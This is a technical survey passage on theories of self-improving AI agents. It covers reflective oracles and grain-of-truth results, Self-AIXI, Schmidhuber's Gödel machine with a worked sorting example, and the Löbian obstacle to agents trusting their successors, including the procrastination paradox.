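A self-improving agent may have to deal with copies or successors that are as capable as it is. Such agents can learn about one another if their beliefs contain what game theorists call a grain of truth, meaning that each agent assigns nonzero probability to the strategies the others actually use. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and each player maximises expected reward.

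It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Every strategy in their class cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, some best responses then fall outside the class. Adding those responses too would change what players believe, and so change the best responses again.

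The strategies that a program can compute with a reflective oracle form a class without this problem. It includes every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the class. A grain of truth does not guarantee good play when the game is unknown, because players may avoid the actions they would learn from. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. They prove that these players approach a Nash equilibrium even in a game they did not know at the start.

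*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the construction to any finite set of symbols and treats actions and percepts separately. It also proves the case Kalai and Lehrer had in mind, where players know the game and maximise expected reward, which the 2016 paper had not fully proved. The announcement, *New paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth*, describes most of the work as spelling out definitions and algorithms that the earlier paper left implicit.

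All these results assume that every player uses the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate agents, but more sensible for one agent that predicts both itself and its environment. The environment then doesn't have to contain an oracle, as long as it is among the agent's hypotheses.

### Self-AIXI: prediction in place of planning

Reflective AIXI still searches through all its possible future actions. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), replace this search with a prediction of what the agent will do. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ (zeta) over policies. It updates $\zeta$ by observing its own actions, and chooses each action by

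$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_{a}\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's formula has a maximum for every future cycle, but this one has a maximum only for the present cycle.

For example, suppose an agent repeatedly has the choice of walking past a door for a reward of 4 or going through it. The door leads to two buttons, one worth 10 and the other 0. At first the agent predicts that it would press either button with equal probability, so it values going through the door at 5 and goes through. Once inside, it compares the buttons directly and presses the better one. After a few rounds, $\zeta$ predicts this choice, and the value of going through the door rises towards 10. Each choice is slightly better than the agent predicted it would make, and later predictions include the improvement.

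Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI in the sense that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^{*}_{\xi}(h_t)-V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h_t)\big]\to 0$$

Here $h_t$ is the history that Self-AIXI has generated by time $t$, $V^{*}_{\xi}$ is the expected reward of AIXI from that point on, and $V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}$ is that of Self-AIXI. The proof first shows that $\zeta$ learns to predict the agent's actions, so that eventually no single change of action looks better by more than a small amount $\beta$. It then concludes that the whole policy falls short of the best one by less than

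$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward relative to one received a cycle earlier. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the limit is about 18 times $\beta$.

The paper does not establish two of the proof's assumptions, one of which is that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class that $\zeta$ covers. Catt and colleagues gave no interesting class with this property, but Wyeth and colleagues later showed that the class of policies computable with a reflective oracle has it.

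The other assumption is the source of $\alpha$. It limits how far the agent's expected reward can fall short of the best possible after the worst alternative to its usual actions. On average, this shortfall must be at most $1+\alpha$ times the shortfall after its usual actions, and $1+\alpha$ must be less than $1/\gamma$, which is about 1.11 when $\gamma=0.9$. The published paper calls a policy that meets this condition "sensible off-policy", while Wyeth calls it "reasonable off-policy". Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in some exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion", and Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown the condition to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

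### Sink or swim

Wyeth credits a researcher known as Diffractor with an example of how the assumption can fail. An agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

Suppose reaching the other island is worth 10, drowning 0 and staying put 9. AIXI values jumping at 10, because it assumes it will choose the best action once in the water. If Self-AIXI thinks it is equally likely to sink or swim, it values jumping at 5 and stays where it is. It would jump only if it were more than 90% sure that it would swim.

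More experience doesn't correct the mistake. Each time the agent stays, $\zeta$ assigns a higher probability to the agent staying next time, but the agent gets no evidence about what it would do in the water. If it fell in, it would compare swimming with sinking and swim. The agent avoided this mistake in the earlier door example because walking past the door was worth only 4, so it went in and saw which button it pressed.

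The off-policy assumption excludes cases like this. When the agent stays, it falls short of the best possible result by about 1, and it predicts that it would fall short by 5 if it jumped. That is five times as much, while the assumption allows at most 1.11 times. In effect, the assumption requires the agent to know that it would swim, even though it has never been in the water.

### What the experiments measured

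Catt and colleagues tested the value of self-prediction by making MC-AIXI-CTW finish its simulated futures with predictions of its own choices instead of random moves, a change that Veness and colleagues had already tried in the cheese maze. The original and the modified agent both ran 500 simulations per decision over 10,000 cycles, and the scores are average rewards over the last 2,000:

| Problem | Random moves | Predicted moves |
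|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

The poker scores appear to be on a different scale from those in the earlier table. Self-prediction helped greatly in the first three problems, and Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in the other two. They ran each agent only once per problem. The original agent can also reach the best scores with more data and computing time.

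The results support using learned habits to guide a search, but they provide little evidence about the convergence theorem. The modified agent still looked several moves ahead, whereas Self-AIXI compares only its immediate actions. Both agents also chose actions at random in 20% of cycles at the start, a rate that later fell towards zero. Random choices can let an agent learn the results of actions it would not otherwise try.

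### Does enough self-trust suffice?

In July 2025, Wyeth described self-reflective AIXI, an agent that combines reflective oracles with Self-AIXI's one-step choice. Like joint AIXI, it uses a single mixture for its actions and percepts, but the oracle places the agent's own policy within the hypothesis class. Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle, the single mixture and the product of two separate mixtures agree up to a constant factor. Choosing between them therefore makes surprisingly little difference to the agent's beliefs, and either kind of agent can learn whether its actions and its environment are connected.

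The agent doesn't assume that it will control its later actions, so it can learn that radiation or some other interference will change them. AIXI does assume this control, which is why it would jump into the water without hesitation. Wyeth suspects an unavoidable trade-off between trusting one's future choices and being able to learn that something might corrupt them.

To find out how much trust is enough, Wyeth tried to prove a theorem for deterministic environments. Let $\psi$ be the true environment and $\psi^{\pi_S}$ the distribution of histories that the agent produces when it acts there. The theorem would say that for every ε there is a δ such that

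$$\xi\ge(1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi_S}\;\Rightarrow\;\pi_S\text{ is ε-optimal}$$

An agent that is nearly certain of its environment and of its own decision rule should act nearly as well as possible. The argument is that the agent expects to choose the best action in the last cycle, so it can correctly value its options in the cycle before, and so on back to the present.

Wyeth later added a note to the post saying that the theorem "is currently broken". The proof treats the agent's estimate of each action's value as if the agent would choose optimally afterwards, but the agent may underestimate actions that it never takes. In the island example, suppose the agent is 99.99% sure that its own rule governs its actions, and the rule tells it to stay. To estimate the value of jumping, it has to suppose that it has jumped. Its rule gave that a probability of zero, so the agent must discard that hypothesis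 and rely on the remaining 0.01% of its beliefs. If most of those predict sinking, the agent stays, which confirms its belief that it follows the rule.

Wyeth thinks a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might repair the proof, but doubts the theorem is true as stated. So besides high confidence in its usual behaviour, the agent needs correct beliefs about what it would do in situations it currently avoids. Adopting a new program could put it in many such situations. Trust based on formal proof, which a later section covers, is meant to give the agent those beliefs without experience.

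### Agents that expect similar agents to act alike

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) develops a similar approach into a general theory. In this theory, each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes the agent together with everything around it. The agent therefore treats its own choices as evidence about other agents that resemble it. Two AI systems might resemble each other because they are copies of the same model or learned similar solutions to the same task.

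This changes what the agent does in a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the agent believes that its copy will make the same choice with probability $c$, the expected score is $3c$ for cooperating and $c+5(1-c)$ for defecting. Cooperating is better when $c$ is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. An agent that treats the copy's choice as fixed would always defect, because defecting gives a higher score against either choice. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium when the game is played once.

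Meulemans and colleagues define "embedded equilibria", which take these similarities into account. They prove that agents with a grain of truth come close to a subjective version, in which each agent responds as well as it can given its own beliefs. They also show that Solomonoff's weights, by favouring simple hypotheses, favour worlds containing similar agents, since one description can cover the parts the agents share. Agents that use these weights therefore expect similarity without a separate assumption.

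Their other main addition is the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that serves as an alternative to the reflective oracle. It can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They prove that it exists, and so that agents can have a grain of truth over a class that includes every computable universe.

The theory may also describe some existing software. Meulemans and colleagues note that AI agents built on large pretrained models already use a single model to predict both actions and percepts. Catt and colleagues suggest using language models as predictors in Self-AIXI. They see a safety advantage in keeping the agent's model of itself separate, because people could then inspect that model, but they warn that a black-box predictor would lose both this advantage and the theoretical guarantees.

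### Why a faster program is worth nothing to them

These agents can represent themselves, but they have no reason to become faster. Suppose reflective AIXI could give up a reward of 1 to install a program that chooses the same actions a million times faster. In the theory, the environment waits for each action however long the calculation takes, so the new program would bring the same rewards as the old one, and the agent would lose 1 by installing it. A clock in the environment would make no difference, because it could count only cycles, not the computation within them.

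Self-reflective AIXI can learn that some events will make it act badly, and avoid them, so it has a reason to reject harmful changes to itself. But its theory assigns no value to most of what engineers call improvement, such as a faster search or a smaller program that does the same job. Wyeth observes that AIXI would not even need a calculator or a notepad. He tried to design a version in which an AIXI-like agent gives brief advice to a slower reasoner, but concluded that the adviser was too powerful for the model to be interesting.

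Wyeth and Hutter call reliance on unlimited computation the main, serious limitation of reflective AIXI. Because of it, they write, "it is not clear how it treats recursive self-improvement", which they leave as a research question. A physical approximation would have to stop searching for the oracle's answers early, so a better search algorithm would give it more accurate answers in the same time. However, the theorems describe only the answers that the search eventually reaches, so they can't be used to compare two programs that both have to stop after a second.

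When Fallenstein and colleagues presented reflective AIXI in 2015, they acknowledged that the reflective oracles it relies on don't exist in the real world. They concluded that real systems would have to be uncertain about mathematical facts, including the results of calculations they have not finished. Researchers have since proposed ways to assign probabilities to such results. Wyeth notes that the best current proposals outperform every method that runs in polynomial time, but take exponential time to run. An agent that used one to decide whether to install a faster program could spend far more time deciding than the program would ever save.

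## Rewriting the program only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. A faster program can raise expected utility because the machine's own computation uses up time in which it could be earning reward. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 work used formal statements that refer to themselves.

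### The parts of the machine

The machine runs for $T$ time steps and carries out one elementary operation in each. Its software has two parts. The problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any learning algorithm, however crude. The proof searcher looks for rewrites of the software and proofs that they would help. A rewrite can change either part or how they share processor time.

The standard utility function is the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life:

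$$u(s,Env)=E_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T}r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s,Env\Big]$$

Here $s$ is everything in the machine's memory, including its program, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution that governs the environment. This formula counts time in operations, so a million steps of proof search leave a million fewer for everything else, whereas AIXI's formula counts time in cycles and ignores the computation between them. The designers can choose another goal, such as maximizing the worst-case reward, as long as they can state it formally.

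They must also supply axioms from which the searcher can reason:

| Axioms about | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The instruction pointer goes up by 1 unless the program jumps |
| Rewards and costs | The input 11 adds 3 to the total reward |
| Environment | Inputs follow some computable probability distribution |
| Uncertainty | The usual rules of arithmetic and probability |
| Initial state | Bits 7 to 9 of the memory start as 010 |
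| Utility | The formula above |

The axioms about the initial state cover the searcher's own code, so the machine can prove theorems about its own future behaviour. A program can contain its own full description, so this isn't circular.

The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques, which build proofs using a fixed set of instructions. One instruction adds an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. No instruction can add a line that doesn't follow, so the machine never has to check a finished proof for mistakes. Observations enter the proofs through another instruction, which reads part of the memory and adds the result as a theorem, for example that bits 6 to 9 held 1001 at step 7,775,555.

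The proof searcher uses a version of Levin search. Each technique $w$ has a starting probability $P(w)$, which is lower for longer techniques. In phase $i$, the searcher runs every technique with $P(w)\ge 2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps. Suppose a technique has a probability of 1/1,024 and needs $2^{20}$ steps, about a million, to produce its proof. It gets that many steps in phase 30. By the end of that phase, the whole search has taken at most about two billion steps, some 2,000 times as many as if the searcher had known which technique to run. For a technique with a probability of $2^{-100}$, the factor is about 10³⁰.

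The Gödel machine's proof search is still an advance on that of AIXItl, whose search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The Gödel machine's search time grows exponentially only with the length of a program that outputs the proof, and a short program can output a very long proof if the proof is repetitive.

### The target theorem

The candidate rewrite is a program called *switchprog*. The machine runs it only after proving a target theorem of this form:

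$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)\big]\;>\;u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

The symbol ⊕ means that we set one bit of the machine's state at time $t_1$, the switchbit, to the value shown. The machine runs the rewrite if the bit is 1, and keeps its present software and goes on searching if it is 0. The theorem therefore means that switching at $t_1$ has a higher expected utility than continuing to search.

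The time $t_1$ must be slightly in the future, because checking the theorem and setting the bit take time. If too little time remains, the machine leaves the bit at 0. Otherwise it sets the bit, waits until $t_1$ has passed and transfers control to *switchprog*, which can overwrite all the software, including the searcher.

### Replacing a sorting routine

Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 for each job it completes, and each job includes sorting a list of 1,000 entries. Its routine compares every entry with every other, which takes about 500,000 steps. The rest of the job takes 100,000. The searcher comes up with merge sort, a standard method that sorts short stretches of the list and then combines them, and needs only about 10,000 steps. Installing it would take 10 million steps, and the solver has a billion left. (The searcher runs on a small extra share of the machine's time, too small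 to affect the comparison.)

To justify the change, the machine has to prove that

1. merge sort returns the same list as the old routine for every list that can occur, and leaves the rest of the memory alone;
2. it takes about 10,000 steps on this hardware;
3. finishing jobs sooner will bring more reward, which would be false if customers sent only one job a day;
4. the gain exceeds the cost of installation;
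5. the machine would not do better by waiting for another rewrite.

The steps already spent on the search don't count against installing the new routine, because they are gone either way, but they do leave less time to benefit from it. With fewer than about 12 million steps left, installing merge sort would reduce the total number of jobs the machine completes.

The waiting requirement makes the target theorem much more demanding than a comparison of two routines. Suppose that halfway through the remaining time the searcher would find another rewrite that cuts each job to 50,000 steps and takes the same 10 million steps to install.

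| What the machine does now | Jobs completed |
|---|---|
| Keeps the old routine for good | 1,700 |
| Installs merge sort and deletes the searcher | 9,000 |
| Waits for the better rewrite | 10,600 |
| Installs merge sort and keeps the searcher | 14,300 |

A rewrite that installed merge sort but deleted the searcher would complete more than five times as many jobs as the old routine. Its target theorem would still be false, because waiting would be better than making that rewrite now. The target theorem is true for the rewrite that keeps the searcher.

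A real machine would not know what its search would find, so it would have to prove something about the whole range of possibilities. Schmidhuber notes that it needn't calculate either utility, only determine which is higher. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes a negligible part of the machine's life to install, it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. He expects such limited changes to be easier to justify than total rewrites. In his example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8:00 pm and the shops close at 8:30. It can prove that it should leave now without working out the best route.

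### Optimal relative to the axioms

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem covers any rewrite the machine adopts in this way. If the axioms are consistent, starting the rewrite has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This is because not switching means continuing the search, so its utility already reflects every rewrite the search might produce later. If one of those made it worth waiting, the target theorem would be false, and the machine should not have been able to prove it.

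The theorem also covers the effects of a rewrite on later rewrites. A change that installed a careless searcher would have to be worthwhile even after counting everything that searcher did later. The machine may also replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the current one, so it can't adopt a function just because it assigns enormous rewards.

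"Globally optimal" is a weaker description than it sounds, because a rewrite is compared with what the present searcher would go on to achieve. A worse searcher therefore makes it easier for a mediocre rewrite to qualify. In the sorting example, if the searcher were too slow to find the better rewrite in the machine's lifetime, waiting would be worth only 1,700 jobs, and the rewrite that deletes the searcher would pass.

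Consistent axioms can still be false, so consistency alone doesn't guarantee that the theorem holds in the real world. Suppose one axiom states that no job contains more than 1,000 entries, and the new routine sorts them in a fixed space of that size. The proof that this is safe may be flawless, but if a customer sends 1,200 entries, the last 200 could overwrite part of the program.

Detecting the error might not help the machine. It would record as a theorem that the job has 1,200 entries, which contradicts the axiom. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, including the target theorem for any rewrite. Schmidhuber's remedy is to use probabilities. If the axioms give long lists a chance of one in a million, a long list doesn't contradict them. He thinks a realistic machine should also use probabilities for its own hardware, because physical hardware makes errors. But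 a probability can be wrong too, and then the machine may accept harmful rewrites without ever deriving a contradiction.

Designers can make the environment axioms less likely to be false by weakening them, for example by assuming only that the world follows some computable distribution. But that assumption contains no information about customers or lists, so the machine could prove very little from it about the value of faster sorting.

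### Starting from AIXItl

Schmidhuber suggests using AIXItl as a Gödel machine's initial problem solver. AIXItl starts with an enormous search through proofs, and it cannot break off that search or find a quicker method. The Gödel machine's proof searcher could do either, because it can rewrite AIXItl like any other software in the machine.

In Schmidhuber's example, the machine can earn the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. AIXItl earns nothing during its initial search. If the axioms describe the lever, there is a short proof that the machine should interrupt AIXItl and start pressing.

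The combination has other advantages over AIXItl alone. A Gödel machine has to prove only what bears on its present choice, whereas AIXItl needs proofs that cover every possible history. The Gödel machine's utility function also accounts for the resources used in computing, which Hutter's analysis leaves out when it treats the initial search as a constant.

But the lever proof is short because the designers described the lever in the axioms. If the axioms contained only AIXItl's own assumptions, the machine would have to prove that a shortcut brings more reward on average across all computable environments, and no program can calculate that average exactly. AIXItl would still be running its initial search, so the machine would do nothing useful until the searcher found the proof. An ordinary learning algorithm would make a better first program for a physical machine, though its guarantees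 are weaker.

### Improvements without proofs

Some improvements can't be proved to be improvements. Gödel showed that if a formal system is consistent, includes enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list, then some true statements can't be proved in it. A target theorem can be one of them. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) also proves that no procedure can decide in general whether a change to a program is an improvement. Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine can't overcome the limits of computation and proof. It skips any improvement that it can't prove.

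He gives two reasons not to worry. The first is that the undecidability results concern infinite classes of cases, whereas a machine with a limited life will meet only a limited number of events. The second is that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, ["humans cannot do much either"]. The first reason is sound, although a proof about finitely many events may still be too long to find. The second is wrong about how people improve software. An engineer can train a neural network on more data and test whether it performs better without first proving that it will. A Gödel machine may run the same test, but can adopt the new network only if it can prove from the results and its axioms that switching is worthwhile.

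### The implementation

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on building a Gödel machine in the early 2010s. Their chapter *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* appeared in 2012 in *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Wang and Goertzel. It deals largely with self-reflective systems, programs that can inspect and change themselves as they run. Steunebrink describes Sleight, a self-reflective system he built, in Muehlhauser's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013).

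Sleight is a virtual machine (a simulated computer) whose programs can read and change their own source code, their variables and the list of function calls they have yet to finish. It divides its work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On a desktop computer of the time, this gave a program about 50 million chances a second to examine itself. A program can easily cripple itself by changing itself, but it can't crash the virtual machine.

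Older self-reflective languages were based on the idea of an endless tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs), each running the one below. A program could change the rules by which it ran by moving up a level. Steunebrink objects that an endless tower has no definite rules of operation as a whole. A Gödel machine needs such rules because its hardware axioms must describe exactly how its software runs. Sleight achieves the same effect with a single interpreter and a stack of its saved states, a design Steunebrink calls a "reflective bungalow".

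By October 2013, Steunebrink thought the problem of inspecting and safely changing running code was solved, but the project did not yet have a way to justify the changes. He was still writing out Sleight's rules of operation in a form that a program running on it could reason about. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, since they usually assume that facts don't change during reasoning, and these facts would include the prover's own changing memory.

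No full Gödel machine exists. Zhang and colleagues find that later self-improving systems, including some named after the Gödel machine, rely on benchmarks or statistical estimates instead of proofs. Steunebrink had doubts about starting a Gödel machine and waiting for results. He told Muehlhauser that people might have to spend a lot of time testing and correcting a growing system, much as they do with children.

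### What better theorem provers can supply

An old objection to the design is that computers can't find difficult proofs without human help at the crucial points. Schmidhuber answered by citing the four colour theorem, whose proof depends on a large computer search, and by noting that people also struggle to find difficult proofs.

The objection is much weaker now. In 2012, Georges Gonthier's team finished a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, a major result about finite symmetries, after six years of work. By 2024, AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, could find proofs itself. After people translated that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems into a formal language, it solved three of the six, and a computer checked every step.

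The olympiad problems and the odd order theorem already had human proofs, but even a prover that could settle any open conjecture would supply only part of what a Gödel machine needs. In the sorting example, it could prove that merge sort gives the same output as the old routine and takes fewer steps. Both are statements about programs that follow from the code and the hardware axioms. The machine wouldn't have to depend on a large, opaque prover being correct, because a small program can check each line of the proof.

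Whether faster sorting will bring more reward depends on the customers, and the axioms about them are guesses. A proof checker would detect a faulty inference from those axioms, but not that customers have started sending longer lists. The target theorem also compares two choices at a particular moment, which may pass before the proof is finished. The odd order theorem has neither problem, because mathematicians agree on the axioms behind it and it stays true however long the proof takes.

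The machine itself is also harder to describe if its problem solver is a modern neural network. The axioms can list billions of weights exactly, but nobody knows a short argument that derives the network's expected reward in an open-ended world from that list. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out a similar difficulty in proving that an AI system will behave ethically, and its preface proposes estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it.

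Better provers are therefore most useful to a self-improving agent for changes that save time or memory without changing its behaviour. Even then, the agent has to prove that switching is better than waiting, and that proof has to account for the rewrites it will accept afterwards. It will accept them because its searcher has proved them useful, so it seems to need a proof that whatever its searcher proves is true.

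## Trusting a successor that reasons as well as its maker

No consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can produce that proof about itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequences for self-improving agents in a 2013 draft and called the problem the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. They were looking for tiling agents, whose design can repeat like tiles from one version to the next because each version can justify building another of the same kind.

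### Trust without prediction

An agent needs such a proof because it can't predict and check everything a cleverer successor will do. If it could, it would already be as clever as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a smarter successor in abstract terms. For example, a programmer can't predict the moves of a chess program that plays better than she does, but she can expect it to beat her because she knows what it is searching for and how well it searches.

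The AIXI formula does not allow this kind of reasoning, because it values an action by working out the best action in every situation that could follow. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, defines a Vingean agent as one that can choose an action without fully planning its later ones. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual theory of expected utility does not describe such agents, so they study agents that use formal proofs. A single proof can cover everything a program might do, without anyone running it. MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but considers proofs the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

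### The step a system can't prove about itself

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe. It is considering building a faster child that follows the same rule with the same system. The parent could try to justify building the child as follows.

1. The child will take an action only if it has a proof in $T$ that the action is safe.
2. If $T$ proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
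3. Therefore, everything the child does will be safe.

The parent can prove the first step by reading the child's program. The second step is the obstacle. Write $\Box A$ for "$T$ proves $A$". The parent needs $T$ to prove $\Box A\to A$ whenever $A$ states that some action is safe. Löb's theorem, from 1955, is

$$\text{If } T\vdash \Box A\to A,\ \text{ then } T\vdash A$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". So $T$ can vouch for its own proofs of $A$ only if it already proves $A$. If it could vouch for its safety proofs in general, it would prove every action safe, including dropping an anvil on the agent's processor.

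To see why, let $A$ be "dropping the anvil is safe" and assume that $T$ proves $\Box A\to A$. Logicians can construct a self-referential statement $S$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $S$, then $A$".

| Line | What $T$ proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $S\leftrightarrow(\Box S\to A)$ | The construction of $S$ |
| 2 | $\Box S\to(\Box\Box S\to\Box A)$ | $T$ can describe how its own rules of inference apply to line 1 |
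| 3 | $\Box S\to\Box\Box S$ | Checking a proof is a finite calculation, which $T$ can carry out |
| 4 | $\Box S\to\Box A$ | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | $\Box S\to A$ | Line 4 and the assumption |
| 6 | $S$ | Lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | $\Box S$ | Line 6 has a proof, which $T$ can check |
| 8 | $A$ | Lines 5 and 7 |

Gödel's result that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency is a special case of Löb's theorem. If $A$ is "0 = 1", then $\Box A\to A$ amounts to "$T$ is consistent", which $T$ can prove only if $T$ also proves that 0 = 1.

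The argument uses only a few properties of "proves", and many theories assume that "knows" and "believes" have the same properties. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express sentences like $S$. These logics underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid this inconsistency.

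The child may be safe despite this obstacle. The designers who switched on the parent presumably believed that what $T$ proves is true, and they relied on the second step themselves. The parent cannot repeat their argument because it has to reason entirely inside $T$.

### The obstacle for an embedded agent

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) applies this to the embedded agents of Orseau and Ring. Such an agent can't assume, as AIXI does, that its later versions will maximise expected reward, so it has to convince itself that they will behave well.

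Their agent has a fallback policy, which might be to do nothing, and a "suggester", an intelligent component that the designers don't fully trust. The suggester proposes an action with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If a simple checker finds the proof valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise, it uses the fallback. Anyone who believes the theorems of the formal system can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

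Suppose the suggester proposes installing a new version of the agent, with a new suggester and a new fallback. The agent must prove that the new fallback is at least as good as the old one, which may be easy. It must also prove that the new version will do at least as well as the new fallback, which requires knowing that whatever the new checker approves is true. If $T$ could prove this about itself, it could also prove, by Löb's theorem, that every action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy possible.

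In this model, leaving the program alone counts as replacing it with an identical one, so the agent can't justify staying as it is either. *Vingean Reflection* calls one consequence the AI suicide problem. Most agents of this type with a strict safety requirement would want to destroy themselves, because they can't prove they will be safe in the future.

Fallenstein and Soares find that the Gödel machine has the same problem and a second one. Before it rewrites itself, it must prove that the rewrite is strictly better than continuing to search. But it can't prove that its axioms are consistent, and inconsistent axioms would let its searcher prove anything. The searcher might then accept the best possible rewrite by luck. Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any rewrite is better than continuing to search. In the earlier sorting example, it could prove that merge sort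 is faster than the old routine, but not that installing merge sort is better than continuing to search.

### Three levels, three generations

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each child a weaker system than its parent's. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ with added axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ be $T_1$ with the same kind of axioms about $T_1$, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because no system in the series has axioms stating that whatever it proves itself is true.

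An agent that uses $T_3$ can approve a child that uses $T_2$. The child can approve a grandchild that uses $T_1$, and the grandchild can approve a great-grandchild that uses $T_0$. The great-grandchild can't approve a successor by this argument, so the original agent can have only three generations of descendants. The agent in Fallenstein and Soares's example starts at $T_7$, so it can rewrite itself seven times.

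The designers could start at level $10^{100}$, since a short definition covers all the levels, and no physical agent would ever rewrite itself enough times to reach the bottom. But each version can still trust only systems weaker than its own, so it can't rely on a copy of itself or on an equally strong agent that someone else built. The designers also have to believe all the added axioms. Fallenstein and Soares note that every level is consistent if one accepts ZFC plus a further axiom about very large infinite sets.

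### Putting off a task forever

Simply allowing the agent to trust its own system would be a mistake, as Fallenstein and Soares show with an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, it will later either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way, the goal will be achieved, so it is fine to wait. The agent reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

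This is the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC and can't prove that its own proofs are sound avoids the paradox, because it can't justify waiting and so presses the button. An agent that starts at $T_3$ and moves down a level with each delay can put the task off at most three times. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents some bad decisions as well as good ones, and a remedy for it has to keep this protection.

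The paradox depends on the agent not caring when the task gets done. If each step of delay made success worth 10% less, waiting could achieve at most 90% of the value of pressing now, and a consistent agent couldn't prove that waiting was just as good. But many safety goals have no natural deadline, and adding one would change the agent's goal.

### Chains that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft includes a proposal known as Marcello's Waterfall, an infinite series of systems in which each one trusts the next. An agent can rewrite itself any number of times by moving along the series. However, *Vingean Reflection* notes that such an agent procrastinates. In the button example, each version trusts the next to get the task done, so the button is never pressed. The systems still prove that it will be, so some of what they prove is false, even though they may be free of contradictions.

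Fallenstein and Soares describe a safer series of systems, which Fallenstein had found in 2013. Each system accepts the next one's proofs only for statements of the form "for every number $n$, this holds", where a computer can check each case, such as "for every $n$, the agent does not destroy the world in the first $n$ steps". If such a statement were false, a finite calculation would reveal a counterexample, and any system that had proved the statement would be inconsistent. So each system only needs to prove that the next one is consistent. "The button will be pressed eventually" does not have this form, because no finite wait can refute it, so a system can't rely on the next one's proof of it.

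This covers more than simple safety rules. If future utilities count for less and less and a program can compute them, the agent can compare two plans by adding up the utilities from their first $n$ steps and allowing for the most that the remaining steps could contribute. Fallenstein and Soares use this to put a comparison of total expected utility into the required form. The drawback is that an agent never has the same system as its successor. *Vingean Reflection* describes it as undesirable that the agent would want to rewrite itself every time it examined its own code.

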